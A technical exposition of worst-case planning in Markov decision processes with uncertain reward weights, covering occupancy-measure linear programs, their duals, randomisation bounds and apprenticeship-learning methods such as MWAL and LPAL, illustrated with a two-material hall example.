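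Because the best policy may need to be random, solving the ordinary Bellman equation for the least favourable mixture of reward functions can also give the correct maximin value without giving a policy that achieves it. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a one-state problem whose three actions have rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) under two reward functions. The least favourable mixture weights the two functions equally, so the actions have rewards 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Solving the Bellman equation for this mixture at γ = 0.9 gives the correct maximin value, 15. But the resulting policies are to always take the first action or always take the second, and each guarantees 0. The agent reaches 15 only by choosing between these two actions at random with equal probability. Always taking the third action guarantees 10, even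 though that action has the lowest reward under the mixture.

The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. With a known reward, one policy is optimal from every starting state at once. Grand-Clément's Example 4.2 shows how this fails. The agent acts once, and the rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1:

- In state s₀, one action pays 1 − t and the other pays −1. The agent should always take the first.
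- In state s₁, the safe action pays 0 and the gamble pays 2t − 1.

If the agent is certain to start in s₁, it should play safe, because the gamble's worst case is a reward of −1, at t = 0. Now suppose it starts in either state with equal probability. Playing safe in s₁ then guarantees an average reward of only 0, because the good action in s₀ gives no reward at t = 1. Gambling in s₁ half the time gives an average of ¼ for every t, because the gamble's reward rises with t as the reward in s₀ falls.

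The two states hedge each other only if the agent could start in either one. A rectangular set would remove the hedge, because t could then be high in s₀ and low in s₁. The optimal policy can also depend on the starting distribution in constrained problems. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the optimal policy is random for most starting distributions and its action probabilities change with the distribution.

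### When the agent can observe its rewards

Proposition 4.1 doesn't cover an agent that observes its rewards. In the hall, such an agent could choose the first room by coin toss and see whether the material there was worth anything. If it was, the agent enters the same room again for a total of 2. If not, it enters the other room for a total of 1. Under either candidate it averages 1.5, compared with a maximum of 1 for an agent that can't see its rewards. No stationary policy can do this, because the second choice depends on what the agent saw on the first visit.

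This gain disappears if the candidate set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The set for the hall would then include the weights (0.5, 0.5), under which a kilogram of either material is worth 0.5. Under those weights, an agent can't earn more than 1 from any pair of visits, even if it knows the weights in advance.

Grand-Clément's general argument has the same form. If the set of reward functions is convex and compact, a minimax theorem guarantees that it contains a function whose best achievable value equals the maximin value. Observing rewards can at most tell the agent which function is true, and an agent that knows this one is true still can't achieve more than the maximin value. Observing rewards therefore can't raise the guarantee above what a stationary policy already achieves.

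For an agent that can't see its rewards, adding mixtures of the reward functions makes no difference. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy never does worse under a mixture than under the worst function in it. A modeller used to that setting might add the mixtures for convenience. If the agent does see its rewards, adding the mixtures lowers the guarantee in the hall from 1.5 to 1. This protects against a case that the owner has ruled out, because the owner needs only one of the materials.

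Despite this result, an agent with a convex set can benefit from using what it sees. Suppose the true weights are (q, 1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1. An agent that tosses a coin for the first room and then enters the room with the more valuable material averages 0.5 plus the larger of q and 1 − q, which is at least 1. An agent that tosses a fresh coin at every visit averages 1 for every q. The two policies have the same guarantee, but the one that learns does better for every q except 0.5.

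Using observed rewards well can be difficult even when there are only a few possible reward functions. In *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, Kwon and Caramanis (2021) study agents that face a randomly chosen reward function in each episode without being told which one, so the environment is only partly observable. Even with two reward functions, they needed new techniques for an agent to learn a near-optimal policy in a polynomial number of episodes.

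For the per-policy minimum, the comparison with the standard problem is as follows:

| Property | Known reward | Worst case over candidate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The Bellman equation gives the optimal value | Yes | For rectangular sets; otherwise the answer may be too low |
| A stationary policy suffices | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't observe its rewards |
| A deterministic stationary policy suffices | Yes | Not in general |
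| One policy is optimal from every starting state | Yes | Not in general |
| The plan stays optimal if the agent re-plans midway | Yes | Not in general |
| Observing rewards can raise the guaranteed value | No | Yes for a finite list, no for a convex compact set |

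## The linear program over occupancy measures

A linear program maximises a linear function of some variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software routinely solves large ones. Finding a maximin policy becomes a linear program if the planner first chooses how often to visit each state and take each action there, and then works out the policy from those frequencies. Using the policy's action probabilities as the variables would not give a linear program, because a policy's value is not a linear function of them.

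### Averaging visits instead of action probabilities

An example from Grand-Clément, restated here for a robot, shows the problem with optimising over action probabilities. The robot comes to a fork, then to a second fork on whichever branch it takes, and it reaches its target only if it turns the same way both times. Always turning left and always turning right are both optimal. Averaging these two policies state by state makes the robot toss a fair coin at each fork, so it misses the target half the time. The average of two optimal policies can therefore be a poor policy, which rules out the usual methods of convex optimisation.

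Averaging the occupancy measures avoids this. The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times a policy visits state s and takes action a there. Ignoring discounting, the averaged measure is ½ for each turn at the first fork, ½ for turning left at the left-hand fork, ½ for turning right at the right-hand fork, and 0 for the two wrong turns. Dividing each value by the total for its fork gives a policy that turns left or right with equal probability at the first fork and then turns the same way at the next, so it always reaches the target.

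### The flow constraints

A planner can't pick the numbers x(s, a) freely, because an agent can only leave a state as often as it enters it. Let p₀(s) be the probability that the process starts in s. Every visit to s either happens at the start or follows a step from some state s′ with some action a′. A step at time t carries the discount γ^t and leads to s with probability P(s′, a′, s), and the resulting visit carries the discount γ^(t+1). Each unit of x(s′, a′) therefore contributes γ·P(s′, a′, s) to the visits to s. Adding everything up gives one equation per state:

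Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s),

where the sum on the left is over actions a, and the sum on the right is over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is what leaves s, and the right side is what starts there plus what arrives. Together with the condition that no x(s, a) is negative, these are the Bellman flow constraints.

Adding the equations for all states shows that the total of x equals 1 plus γ times itself, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Some papers, including *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025), multiply x by 1 − γ to turn it into a probability distribution.

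Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints. The method also needs the converse, that any x satisfying the constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy. Otherwise the program could return a solution that no agent can carry out. Syed and colleagues prove that x is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy from the previous section, π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, b).

The proof starts from any x that satisfies the constraints and defines π by this formula. Then x(s, a) is π(s, a) times the total for s, and replacing that total by the right side of the flow constraint gives

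x(s, a) = π(s, a) · [ p₀(s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s) ].

The true occupancy measure of π satisfies the same equations, because π takes action a on a fraction π(s, a) of its visits to s. It remains to prove that the equations have only one solution. Suppose two solutions differ by d. The starting term cancels, which leaves

d(s, a) = γ · π(s, a) · Σ d(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s).

For each pair (s′, a′), the products π(s, a)·P(s′, a′, s) add up to 1 over all pairs (s, a). The sum of the absolute values of d is therefore at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the sum is zero, so the two solutions are the same and x is the occupancy measure of π. Syed and colleagues instead use a theorem about diagonally dominant matrices to show that the two solutions are the same.

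In states that the agent never visits, where the formula for π divides zero by zero, Grand-Clément has the agent choose uniformly at random.

The division is safe here because we assume the agent knows the transition probabilities. It is less safe when a learner has only a log of someone else's behaviour and estimates how much more or less often the optimal policy would take each logged action. Ko and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which such estimates lead to an optimal policy if the learner knows the distribution that generated the log. With only a finite sample, the usual way of extracting the policy fails with a probability that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

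### From a known reward to the worst candidate

For a known reward r(s, a), the value of a policy is Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a), which is linear in x. The ordinary planning problem is therefore a linear program that maximises this sum subject to the flow constraints. The corners of the feasible region are the occupancy measures of deterministic stationary policies. A linear function over such a region always has a maximum at a corner, so an agent with a known reward does not need to randomise.

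With candidate weights w1 to wK, the same x gives K values, one for each candidate. The maximin problem is to make the smallest of them as large as possible. The minimum of several linear functions isn't linear, but a single extra variable B takes care of it:

maximise B subject to

- B ≤ Σ x(s, a) · wk·φ(s), for each candidate k,
- the flow constraint for each state,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action.

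The linear program solves the per-policy minimum exactly, because for a fixed x the largest B that the constraints allow is the smallest of the K values, which is the policy's worst case. Maximising over x as well gives the highest worst case of any stationary policy, because the feasible x are exactly the occupancy measures of stationary policies. Policies with memory can't do better unless the agent observes its rewards, as the previous section explained.

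McMahan and colleagues gave this program in 2003, with costs in place of rewards. They also suggest a use that involves no uncertainty. In a contest for welding robots, one judge cares about speed, another about power consumption and a third about precision, and each can eliminate a robot. If we treat each judge as a candidate, the program finds the policy whose lowest score is highest. Syed and colleagues use nearly the same program for learning from an expert, but subtract the expert's value from each candidate's value.

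The program has one variable for each state and action, plus B. Apart from the sign conditions, it has one constraint per state and one per candidate. For a robot on a 12-by-12 grid with four actions and 50 candidate weight vectors, that makes 577 variables and 194 constraints. The game matrix from earlier would need a row for each of the 4¹⁴⁴ deterministic policies, an 87-digit number. The program is much smaller because its flow constraints describe all the policies at once instead of listing them.

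### Solving the hall

In the hall, let x_L, x_R and x_S be the expected numbers of visits to the three rooms. The agent makes two visits in all, so x_L + x_R + x_S = 2. The constraints for the two candidates are

B ≤ x_L + 0.4·x_S and B ≤ x_R + 0.4·x_S.

Averaging them gives B ≤ ½·(x_L + x_R + 0.8·x_S), and replacing x_L + x_R by 2 − x_S turns this into

B ≤ 1 − 0.1·x_S.

B is therefore at most 1, and reaches 1 only if the agent never enters S. Both constraints must then hold with B = 1, so the expected numbers of visits are 1 to L, 1 to R and 0 to S.

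These numbers don't determine what happens on a single trip. The agent could enter L and then R, or toss a fresh coin at each visit. Both plans are optimal for the program, although they differ under the per-trajectory minimum. If the model has a separate copy of the hall for each visit, the plan returned depends on the solver. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, so it returns L and then R, or R and then L. An interior-point method tends towards the middle of the optimal solutions, which here is the fresh coin at each visit. An owner who cares about individual trips should therefore check which optimal policy the solver returned.

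### The opponent's problem

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes the opponent who knows the agent's policy and wants the lowest reward.

Suppose the opponent draws candidate k with probability qk. A policy's worst-case value is at most the average of its K values, weighted by these probabilities. That average is the policy's value under the mixed weights Σ qk·wk, and it can't exceed the best value that any policy achieves under those weights. Every mixture q therefore gives an upper limit on what the agent can guarantee. The dual searches for the lowest such limit:

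minimise Σ p₀(s)·v(s) subject to

- v(s) ≥ Σ qk·wk·φ(s) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′)·v(s′), for each state and action,
- qk ≥ 0 for each k, and Σ qk = 1.

For a fixed q, this is the Bellman equation for the mixed weights, with inequalities in place of the maximum over actions.

In the hall, let q be the probability of w1. A visit to L is then worth q on average, a visit to R is worth 1 − q, and a visit to S is worth 0.4, so the agent can get at most 2·max(q, 1 − q, 0.4) from two visits. This bound is smallest at q = ½, where it equals 1. That matches the value of B and confirms that no policy can guarantee more. We used the same equal mixture earlier when we averaged the two constraints to bound B.

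The opponent must be able to randomize over the candidates. If it had to announce a single candidate before the agent chose a policy, the agent would enter the right room twice and collect 2, whichever candidate it was. According to McMahan and colleagues, though, the expected total is the same whether the opponent draws a candidate once at the start or draws again from the same distribution at every step. Only the average weights matter, because the agent's policy doesn't respond to the draws.

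A planner can also use the dual's solution to shorten the list of candidates, because dropping one with zero probability doesn't change the value of the program. McMahan and colleagues solved the game for a robot playing laser tag in a university building, where the opponent could put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions. Four of these 32 options received probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11, which leaves about 1% for the rest.

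### Why the worst mixture doesn't give the policy

A planner that treats the opponent's worst mixture as the true weights can choose a bad policy, as in the three-action problem of Park, Byeon and colleagues. In the hall, entering L twice is worth 1, the highest possible value, under the mixed weights (0.5, 0.5), but its worst case is 0. McMahan and colleagues warn that the deterministic policy obtained from the dual is a best response to the opponent's mixture but is not, in general, the agent's part of the solution.

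A maximin policy must maximise the value under the mixed weights, have the same value under every candidate to which the mixture gives positive probability, and have no lower value under the other candidates. Any policy that meets these conditions is maximin, because its worst-case value equals the upper bound from the dual. In the hall, every policy that avoids S maximises the value under the even mixture, but only those with equal expected visits to L and R also meet the equal-value condition.

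Another reason not to derive the policy from v is that v may be too high in states where the process can't start. The dual's objective multiplies v(s) by p₀(s), which is zero in those states. Grand-Clément gives an example with a known reward in which v is an optimal solution of such a program, but a policy that acts greedily on v earns ¼ when ½ is possible. Linear-programming software normally returns the solutions of both programs together, so the planner can take the policy from x.

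### How much the agent has to randomise

A maximin policy may need to randomise, but only to a limited extent. The usual measure is the number of randomisations, as defined in *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012). A policy that uses m + 1 actions with positive probability in a state has m randomisations there, and the total is the sum over states.

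With K candidates, some maximin policy has at most K − 1 randomisations. The proof consists of counting. Adding a slack variable to each candidate's constraint turns it into an equation, so with n states the program has n + K equations. At a corner of the feasible region, no more variables are non-zero than there are equations. B takes up one of the n + K places, which leaves at most n + K − 1 for the x(s, a). Every state that the agent visits needs at least one action, which uses up n places if it visits them all. At most K − 1 places are left for additional actions. (If the agent never visits some state, that state's equation drops out of the count too.)

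If a candidate's value is above B, its slack variable is positive and also takes up a place in the basis. The number of randomisations is therefore at most one less than the number of candidates that tie for the lowest value. If four of a thousand candidates tie, the planner needs at most three randomisations.

We can check the bound against research on constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping others above fixed thresholds. Suppose we know the maximin value B*, and an agent maximises its value under wK subject to a value of at least B* under each of the other candidates. A maximin policy meets these constraints and has a value of at least B* under wK, so the optimal value under wK is at least B*. Every solution of this problem is therefore a maximin policy, and the problem has K − 1 constraints.

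Under the published bounds, M constraints require at most M randomisations, which yields the same K − 1. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) gives this bound for discounted rewards. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) gives it for long-run averages and also obtains the policy from a linear program. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) extends the discounted result to trials with a fixed number of steps by rewriting them as discounted problems.

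The counting argument also works for other cautious objectives. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of the time, with the fraction chosen in advance. Its linear program has at most two more constraints than states, and one auxiliary variable is always positive, as B is here. The agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, and only between two actions.

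The bound doesn't limit how often the agent tosses a coin. In the problem with one state and two actions, of which only one gives a reward, there are two candidates and one randomisation, but the agent tosses its coin at every step forever. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes another class of optimal policies, which vary with time, where the number of constraints limits how often the agent randomises along any trajectory.

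Another option is to randomise only once. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses which of several random processes to advance. They prove that with W constraints the agent can draw one of W + 1 deterministic rules at the start and follow it throughout. Each rule is optimal for an unconstrained problem whose reward includes a weighted term for each constraint. The hall has two candidates, so it has one constraint, and the corresponding mixed policy uses a single coin toss to choose between L twice and R twice. Both plans are best responses to the even mixture.

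### Candidate sets that are not lists

Sometimes the agent knows limits on the weights but has no list of candidate weights. If the allowed weights form a polytope, a region bounded by finitely many linear inequalities, the planner could list its corners. This would be enough because a given policy's reward is linear in the weights, so some corner is always a worst case. But there may be too many corners to list. For example, if 20 features have weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 10, each corner sets ten weights to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes 184,756 corners.

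Duality avoids the list, as Grand-Clément explains. Write the allowed weights as all w with Gw ≥ h, where G is a matrix and h a vector, and let μ be the policy's feature counts. The worst-case value is

min w·μ over all w with Gw ≥ h,

which is a small linear program of its own. Its dual has the same value:

max h·y over all y ≥ 0 with Gᵀy = μ.

Both the outer and inner problems are now maximizations, so the planner can choose x and y together in a single linear program. It only has to find one suitable y instead of checking every allowed w, as an inner minimum would require. In the example with 20 features, this replaces the 184,756 constraints with 41 additional variables and 20 additional equations.

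Curved sets lead to convex programs, which are also tractable in many cases. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, note that planning is a convex program whenever the objective is a concave function of the occupancy measure. A worst-case value always is, because it is a minimum of linear functions. For example, suppose the weights lie within a distance ρ of an estimate ŵ. The worst weights move from ŵ directly against the feature counts, so the worst-case value is

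ŵ·μ − ρ·‖μ‖,

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector μ. The planner maximises the estimated value minus a penalty. In the hall, with ŵ = (0.5, 0.5) and ρ = 0.3, entering L and then R is worth about 0.58, entering S twice about 0.46 and entering L twice 0.4. All the plans that avoid S have the same estimated value, but the penalty is smallest when the agent collects equal amounts of both materials.

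The equality between the agent's problem and the opponent's also extends to these sets. Grand-Clément's Proposition 4.2, on which the earlier argument about observed rewards relied, states that for any convex and compact set of reward functions

max over π of min over r of V(π, r) = min over r of max over π of V(π, r),

where V(π, r) is the value of policy π under reward function r. The proof replaces π by its occupancy measure. The value is then linear in x for fixed r and linear in r for fixed x, and both range over convex compact sets, which is what the classical minimax theorem requires. The set doesn't have to be rectangular. It does have to be convex, though. With only the two original candidates, the left side is 1 in the hall and the right side is 2, and adding their mixtures brings the right side down to 1.

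### Why uncertain transitions are harder

The agent must know the transition probabilities, because they appear in the flow constraints. If they are uncertain, the same policy has a different occupancy measure under each candidate set of probabilities. A planner could give each candidate its own x and flow constraints, but all these measures would have to come from one policy, so the ratio x(s, a) / Σ x(s, b) would have to be the same for every candidate. This condition isn't linear.

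Finding the worst case of a fixed policy also becomes harder when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Suppose a robot has to pass two doors, each of which sticks with the same unknown probability p. If the first door sticks, the robot takes a detour and still arrives. If the first opens and the second sticks, it is trapped between them. The robot therefore arrives with probability 1 − p(1 − p), which is 1 at both p = 0 and p = 1 but only 0.75 at p = ½. Checking only the two extremes would miss this worst case. With uncertain rewards, checking the extremes is enough, because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward.

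In a longer problem, uncertain transition probabilities multiply each other at every step, and the formula for the value contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on them. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) credits earlier work with a proof that even evaluating one fixed policy is strongly NP-hard for general convex sets of transition probabilities. No known method solves every such problem in polynomial time. The proof encodes integer programs in the linear inequalities that describe the set, so the hardness result covers polytopes too, although they cause no difficulty when only the rewards are uncertain.

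Rectangular sets avoid the problem but lead to the extra caution described earlier. Kumar and colleagues look for another exception in sets that put a single limit on the total deviation from an estimate. They argue that the hardness proof doesn't cover such sets, and they develop a method for evaluating policies on them. These sets are promising, but the problem may still be hard for them.

If rewards and transitions are both uncertain, computing the worst case can be intractable even when the uncertainty set is a rectangular polytope. Grand-Clément's proof, which he found with the help of ChatGPT, uses a problem with a single action, so the planner has no decisions to make. From the starting state, the process jumps to a point in a network. The opponent chooses the probability of landing on each point, and the penalty for landing on a point is the total probability of its neighbours. The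 expected penalty is therefore a sum of products of the opponent's chosen probabilities. By a known theorem, its maximum is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal ω, and finding ω is NP-hard.

The difficulty in this proof is that the reward depends on the next state, so uncertain rewards are multiplied by uncertain probabilities. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this product disappears, and the robust Bellman equation again gives the right answer for convex, compact, rectangular sets. Grand-Clément notes that most papers on the combined problem make this assumption, although it excludes some problems.

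## Apprenticeship learning: doing at least as well as an expert

The linear program in the previous section maximises the reward under the least favourable candidate weights. If the candidates disagree strongly, even the best guaranteed reward may be low. An agent that has watched someone perform the task can instead aim to do at least as well as that person, whatever the true weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced this problem. Three years later, Syed and Schapire turned it into a worst-case planning problem.

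### Matching the expert

In Abbeel and Ng's setting, the agent, or apprentice, knows the features and the transition probabilities but not the weights. It estimates the expert's feature counts, μ_E, by averaging over trajectories from the expert. Under weights w, a policy π with feature counts μ(π) earns w·(μ_E − μ(π)) less than the expert. If the weight vector has length at most 1, this shortfall can't exceed the distance between the two vectors of feature counts. An apprentice with the same feature counts as the expert therefore earns the same reward under every weight vector.

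Their projection algorithm finds such a policy by planning repeatedly. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, restate it in a form that keeps a mixed policy with feature counts μ̄ and repeats three steps:

1. Set the weights to μ_E − μ̄, which rewards the features that the expert collects more of and penalises those that the apprentice collects more of.
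2. Find the best policy for these weights.
3. Add that policy to the mixture, with the probability that brings μ̄ closest to μ_E.

Suppose the expert in the hall enters S twice, which gives feature counts of (0.8, 0.8), and the apprentice starts with L twice, which gives (2, 0). The first weights are (−1.2, 0.8), so the best policy is R twice, which gives (0, 2). The point closest to the expert on the line between (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), so the apprentice tosses one coin to choose between the two plans. The next weights are (−0.2, −0.2), because the apprentice now collects more of both materials than the expert. S twice loses the least under these weights and matches the expert exactly, so the apprentice switches to it entirely. This replaces a policy worth 1 under either candidate with one worth 0.8.

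Syed and Schapire point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee makes the apprentice perform neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

### The smallest advantage over the expert

Their alternative is to maximise the apprentice's smallest advantage over the expert:

v* = max over π of min over k of [ wk·μ(π) − wk·μ_E ].

They assume the true weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The worst case then puts all the weight on a single feature, so the candidates are the vectors with a single 1 and 0 elsewhere, as in the hall. Syed and colleagues later replaced the features with arbitrary known reward functions, so the method works for any finite list of candidates. The true reward may also be a mixture of the candidates, because adding mixtures doesn't change the worst case.

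The value v* is never negative, because it is the maximum over all policies and the apprentice could follow the expert's policy, whose advantage is 0 under every candidate. Syed and Schapire's original proof is longer because they let the apprentice mix only deterministic policies, while the expert may randomise in other ways. They use the minimax theorem to let the opponent choose first. For any mixture of candidates the opponent chooses, some deterministic policy is optimal and so does at least as well as the expert. The apprentice can therefore secure an advantage of at least 0 whatever the opponent chooses.

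If the expert enters S twice, the apprentice can enter L and then R, for an advantage of 0.2 under either candidate. No policy in the hall guarantees more than 1, so v* = 0.2. If the expert enters L twice, no policy does better under w1, so v* = 0 and the only solution is to copy the expert.

In general, v* is zero exactly when the expert is optimal for some mixture of the candidates. No policy has a positive advantage over the expert under such a mixture, so no policy's smallest advantage across the candidates can be positive. Conversely, if v* is zero, then by the minimax theorem there is a mixture under which no policy beats the expert.

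### Why the signs of the weights matter

The apprentice can improve on the expert under every candidate because the weights are known to be non-negative. If it collects more of every feature than the expert does, it earns more reward however the weight is split among the features.

When the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. But an advantage on one is an equal disadvantage on the other, so the smaller of the two is never above zero, and even one such pair forces v* to zero. The apprentice may still be able to collect more of the other features, but the objective no longer rewards it for doing so. If every feature has its negative in the list, the apprentice can only match the expert.

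Abbeel and Ng's objective is the same maximin problem with a different candidate set. If the weights can be any vector of length at most 1, the worst weights point opposite to the difference between the apprentice's and the expert's feature counts, and the apprentice's smallest advantage is minus the distance between those counts. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, let each weight lie between −1 and 1, which replaces that distance with the sum of the absolute differences. Neither value can be positive, so an apprentice that maximises either one copies the expert.

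Syed and colleagues treat the number of candidate reward functions as a measure of how much the apprentice knows. With one candidate, the apprentice faces an ordinary planning problem. At the other extreme, each state-action pair has its own candidate, which gives a reward of 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Every policy's expected discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the apprentice can't exceed the expert's visits to one pair without making fewer visits to another. To do at least as well as the expert under every candidate, it has to reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

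An experiment in a driving simulator shows how much the signs can help. Syed and Schapire gave the apprentice three features, which rewarded speed, avoiding other cars and staying on the road. One of their experts drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection algorithm reproduced both rates. With the new objective, the apprentice drove at medium speed and had no collisions or off-road events. It did the same without an expert, which amounts to setting μ_E to zero and solving the plain maximin problem. With a fast expert indifferent to collisions, the apprentice kept the expert's speed and reduced collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

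### Planning against changing weights

To avoid listing every deterministic policy, Syed and Schapire approximate the solution with an algorithm that Freund and Schapire had developed for repeated games. They call their version MWAL, short for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. It starts with equal probabilities on the candidates, and each round has three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current mixture of candidates, as if that mixture were the true reward.
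2. Compute this policy's advantage over the expert under each candidate.
3. Multiply each candidate's probability by β raised to the power of that advantage, where β is a number between 0 and 1, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

If a policy does badly under a candidate reward function, that candidate gains probability and counts for more when the algorithm chooses the next policy. After T rounds, the apprentice draws one of the T policies at random and follows it throughout.

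In the hall, let the expert enter S twice and let β = ½. The first mixture weights the two materials equally. Every plan that avoids S is worth 1, and we can suppose the planner returns L twice. This plan's advantages are 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 under w1 and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 under w2. The update multiplies the first probability by ½^1.2, or about 0.44, and the second by ½^(−0.8), or about 1.74. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

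In the second round, a visit to R is worth 0.8, a visit to S 0.4 and a visit to L 0.2, so the planner returns R twice. The advantages are now −0.8 and 1.2, and the update restores the equal mixture. The resulting mixed policy uses a single fair coin toss to choose between visiting L twice and visiting R twice. Its expected counts are (1, 1), and its advantage is 0.2 under either candidate, which equals v*.

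Stopping after two rounds is convenient here. After a third round, the mixture would contain "L twice" two times and "R twice" once, and its worst-case value would be 0.67, below the expert's 0.8. With an odd number of rounds T, the worst-case value is 1 − 1/T, so the imbalance matters less as T grows.

Zahavy and colleagues give a short proof that averaging the policies works in general. Each round's policy is the best one for the current mixture, and the best policy for any mixture has an advantage of at least v*, so the average advantage over all the rounds is also at least v*. The update rule ensures that the opponent does almost as well as if it had used the best single mixture from the start. Under a fixed mixture, the average advantage over the rounds equals the advantage of the final mixed policy. The final policy's worst-case advantage is therefore at least v*, minus an error that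 shrinks as 1/√T.

To keep the total error below ε, it suffices to run

T ≥ 9·ln K / ( 2·(ε′·(1 − γ))² )

rounds, where K is the number of features. Here ε′ is one third of what remains of ε after subtracting allowances for imperfect planning, imperfect estimates and features that can't express the true reward exactly. With three features that range from −1 to 1, γ = 0.9 and a permitted error of 1, this comes to more than 4,400 rounds. A similar bound asks for more than 8,600 expert trajectories to make the guarantee hold with 95% probability. Both figures cover the worst case. The number of features matters little, since 300 features would need only about five times as many rounds as three. For the projection algorithm, the corresponding bound grows in proportion to K·ln K.

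### From a mixed policy to a stationary one

The algorithm returns a mixture of up to T policies, which is awkward to store and explain. Under the true weights, at least one of these policies does as well as the average, but the apprentice can't tell which.

Syed and colleagues instead combine all the policies into a single stationary one. Suppose the mixture follows policy j with probability λj, and let xj be the occupancy measure of that policy. In state s, the stationary policy takes action a with probability

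π(s, a) = Σ λj·xj(s, a) / Σ λj·xj(s, b),

where the upper sum is over policies and the lower sum is over policies and all actions b. This is the earlier formula for recovering a policy from an occupancy measure, applied to the average of the xj. The mixed policy and the stationary policy therefore have the same value under every candidate.

The formula gives a policy more influence in the states it visits often. Suppose two policies are equally likely, and the first visits a fork nine times and always turns left, while the second visits it once and turns right. The stationary policy then turns left at the fork 90% of the time.

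The conversion works for any mixed policy, including those from the projection algorithm, as long as the planner can compute the occupancy measures. The planner can get them by solving a linear program in each round's planning step, because the solution is an occupancy measure.

### One linear program instead of many rounds

If linear programs can do the planning, they can also solve the whole problem at once. Syed and colleagues call this method LPAL, for linear programming apprenticeship learning. It is the program from the previous section with the expert's estimated value V̂k subtracted in the constraint for each candidate:

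B ≤ Σ x(s, a)·wk·φ(s) − V̂k.

If every V̂k is within ε of the expert's true value, the optimal B is at least v* − ε. Adding back the estimates lowers the bound by at most another ε, so the apprentice's value under each candidate is at least the expert's value plus v* − 2ε. The iterative method gives essentially the same guarantee but requires repeated planning.

Syed and colleagues compared the running times on square grids, where each move had a 30% chance of landing in a random cell. They divided each grid into regions, with one feature per region, and drew a sparse set of true weights at random. The expert was optimal for these weights, and the algorithms received its exact values. The table gives the average time in seconds, over ten trials with 64 regions, until an apprentice reached 95% of the expert's value. The three iterative variants differ in how they plan in each round.

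| Grid | Value iteration | Policy iteration | Linear program in each round | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 64 × 64 | 114 | 85 | 3,652 | 31 |
| 256 × 256 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

On the largest grid, LPAL took about ten minutes and the slowest variant took more than eight hours. Syed and colleagues suspect that the slowest variant loses time restarting the solver in every round. LPAL was only about three times as fast as the other two variants at that size, but its advantage grows with the number of features. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 regions, LPAL took 11 seconds and the three iterative variants took between 1,128 and 2,321 seconds. Value iteration and policy iteration have to evaluate each round's policy separately for every feature, which probably explains much of the difference.

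These tests measured speed alone. The expert was optimal for the true weights, so no apprentice could have done better than the expert.

### Why the faster method drove worse

In a second set of tests, Syed and colleagues returned to the driving simulator with experts that left room for improvement. Each expert was optimal for one of the three features and mediocre on the other two. They scored every policy under 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors and averaged the results:

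| Expert | Expert's score | Iterative method | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

(The highest possible totals were 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other features. If the random weights had added up to 1, no policy could have averaged more than 6.7, so their scale must have been larger. A common scale doesn't affect the ranking.)

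Both methods have the same theoretical guarantee and both beat every expert, but LPAL gained less than half as much as the iterative method. Syed and colleagues say this is because LPAL fails to break "ties" between policies that are better than the expert.

The fast expert already has the highest possible value for speed, so v* = 0. Any policy that is equally fast, and no worse on the other two features, has a smallest advantage of 0 and is an optimal solution of the linear program. Both the expert's own policy and one that avoids every collision it can without slowing down are optimal, so the solver may return either.

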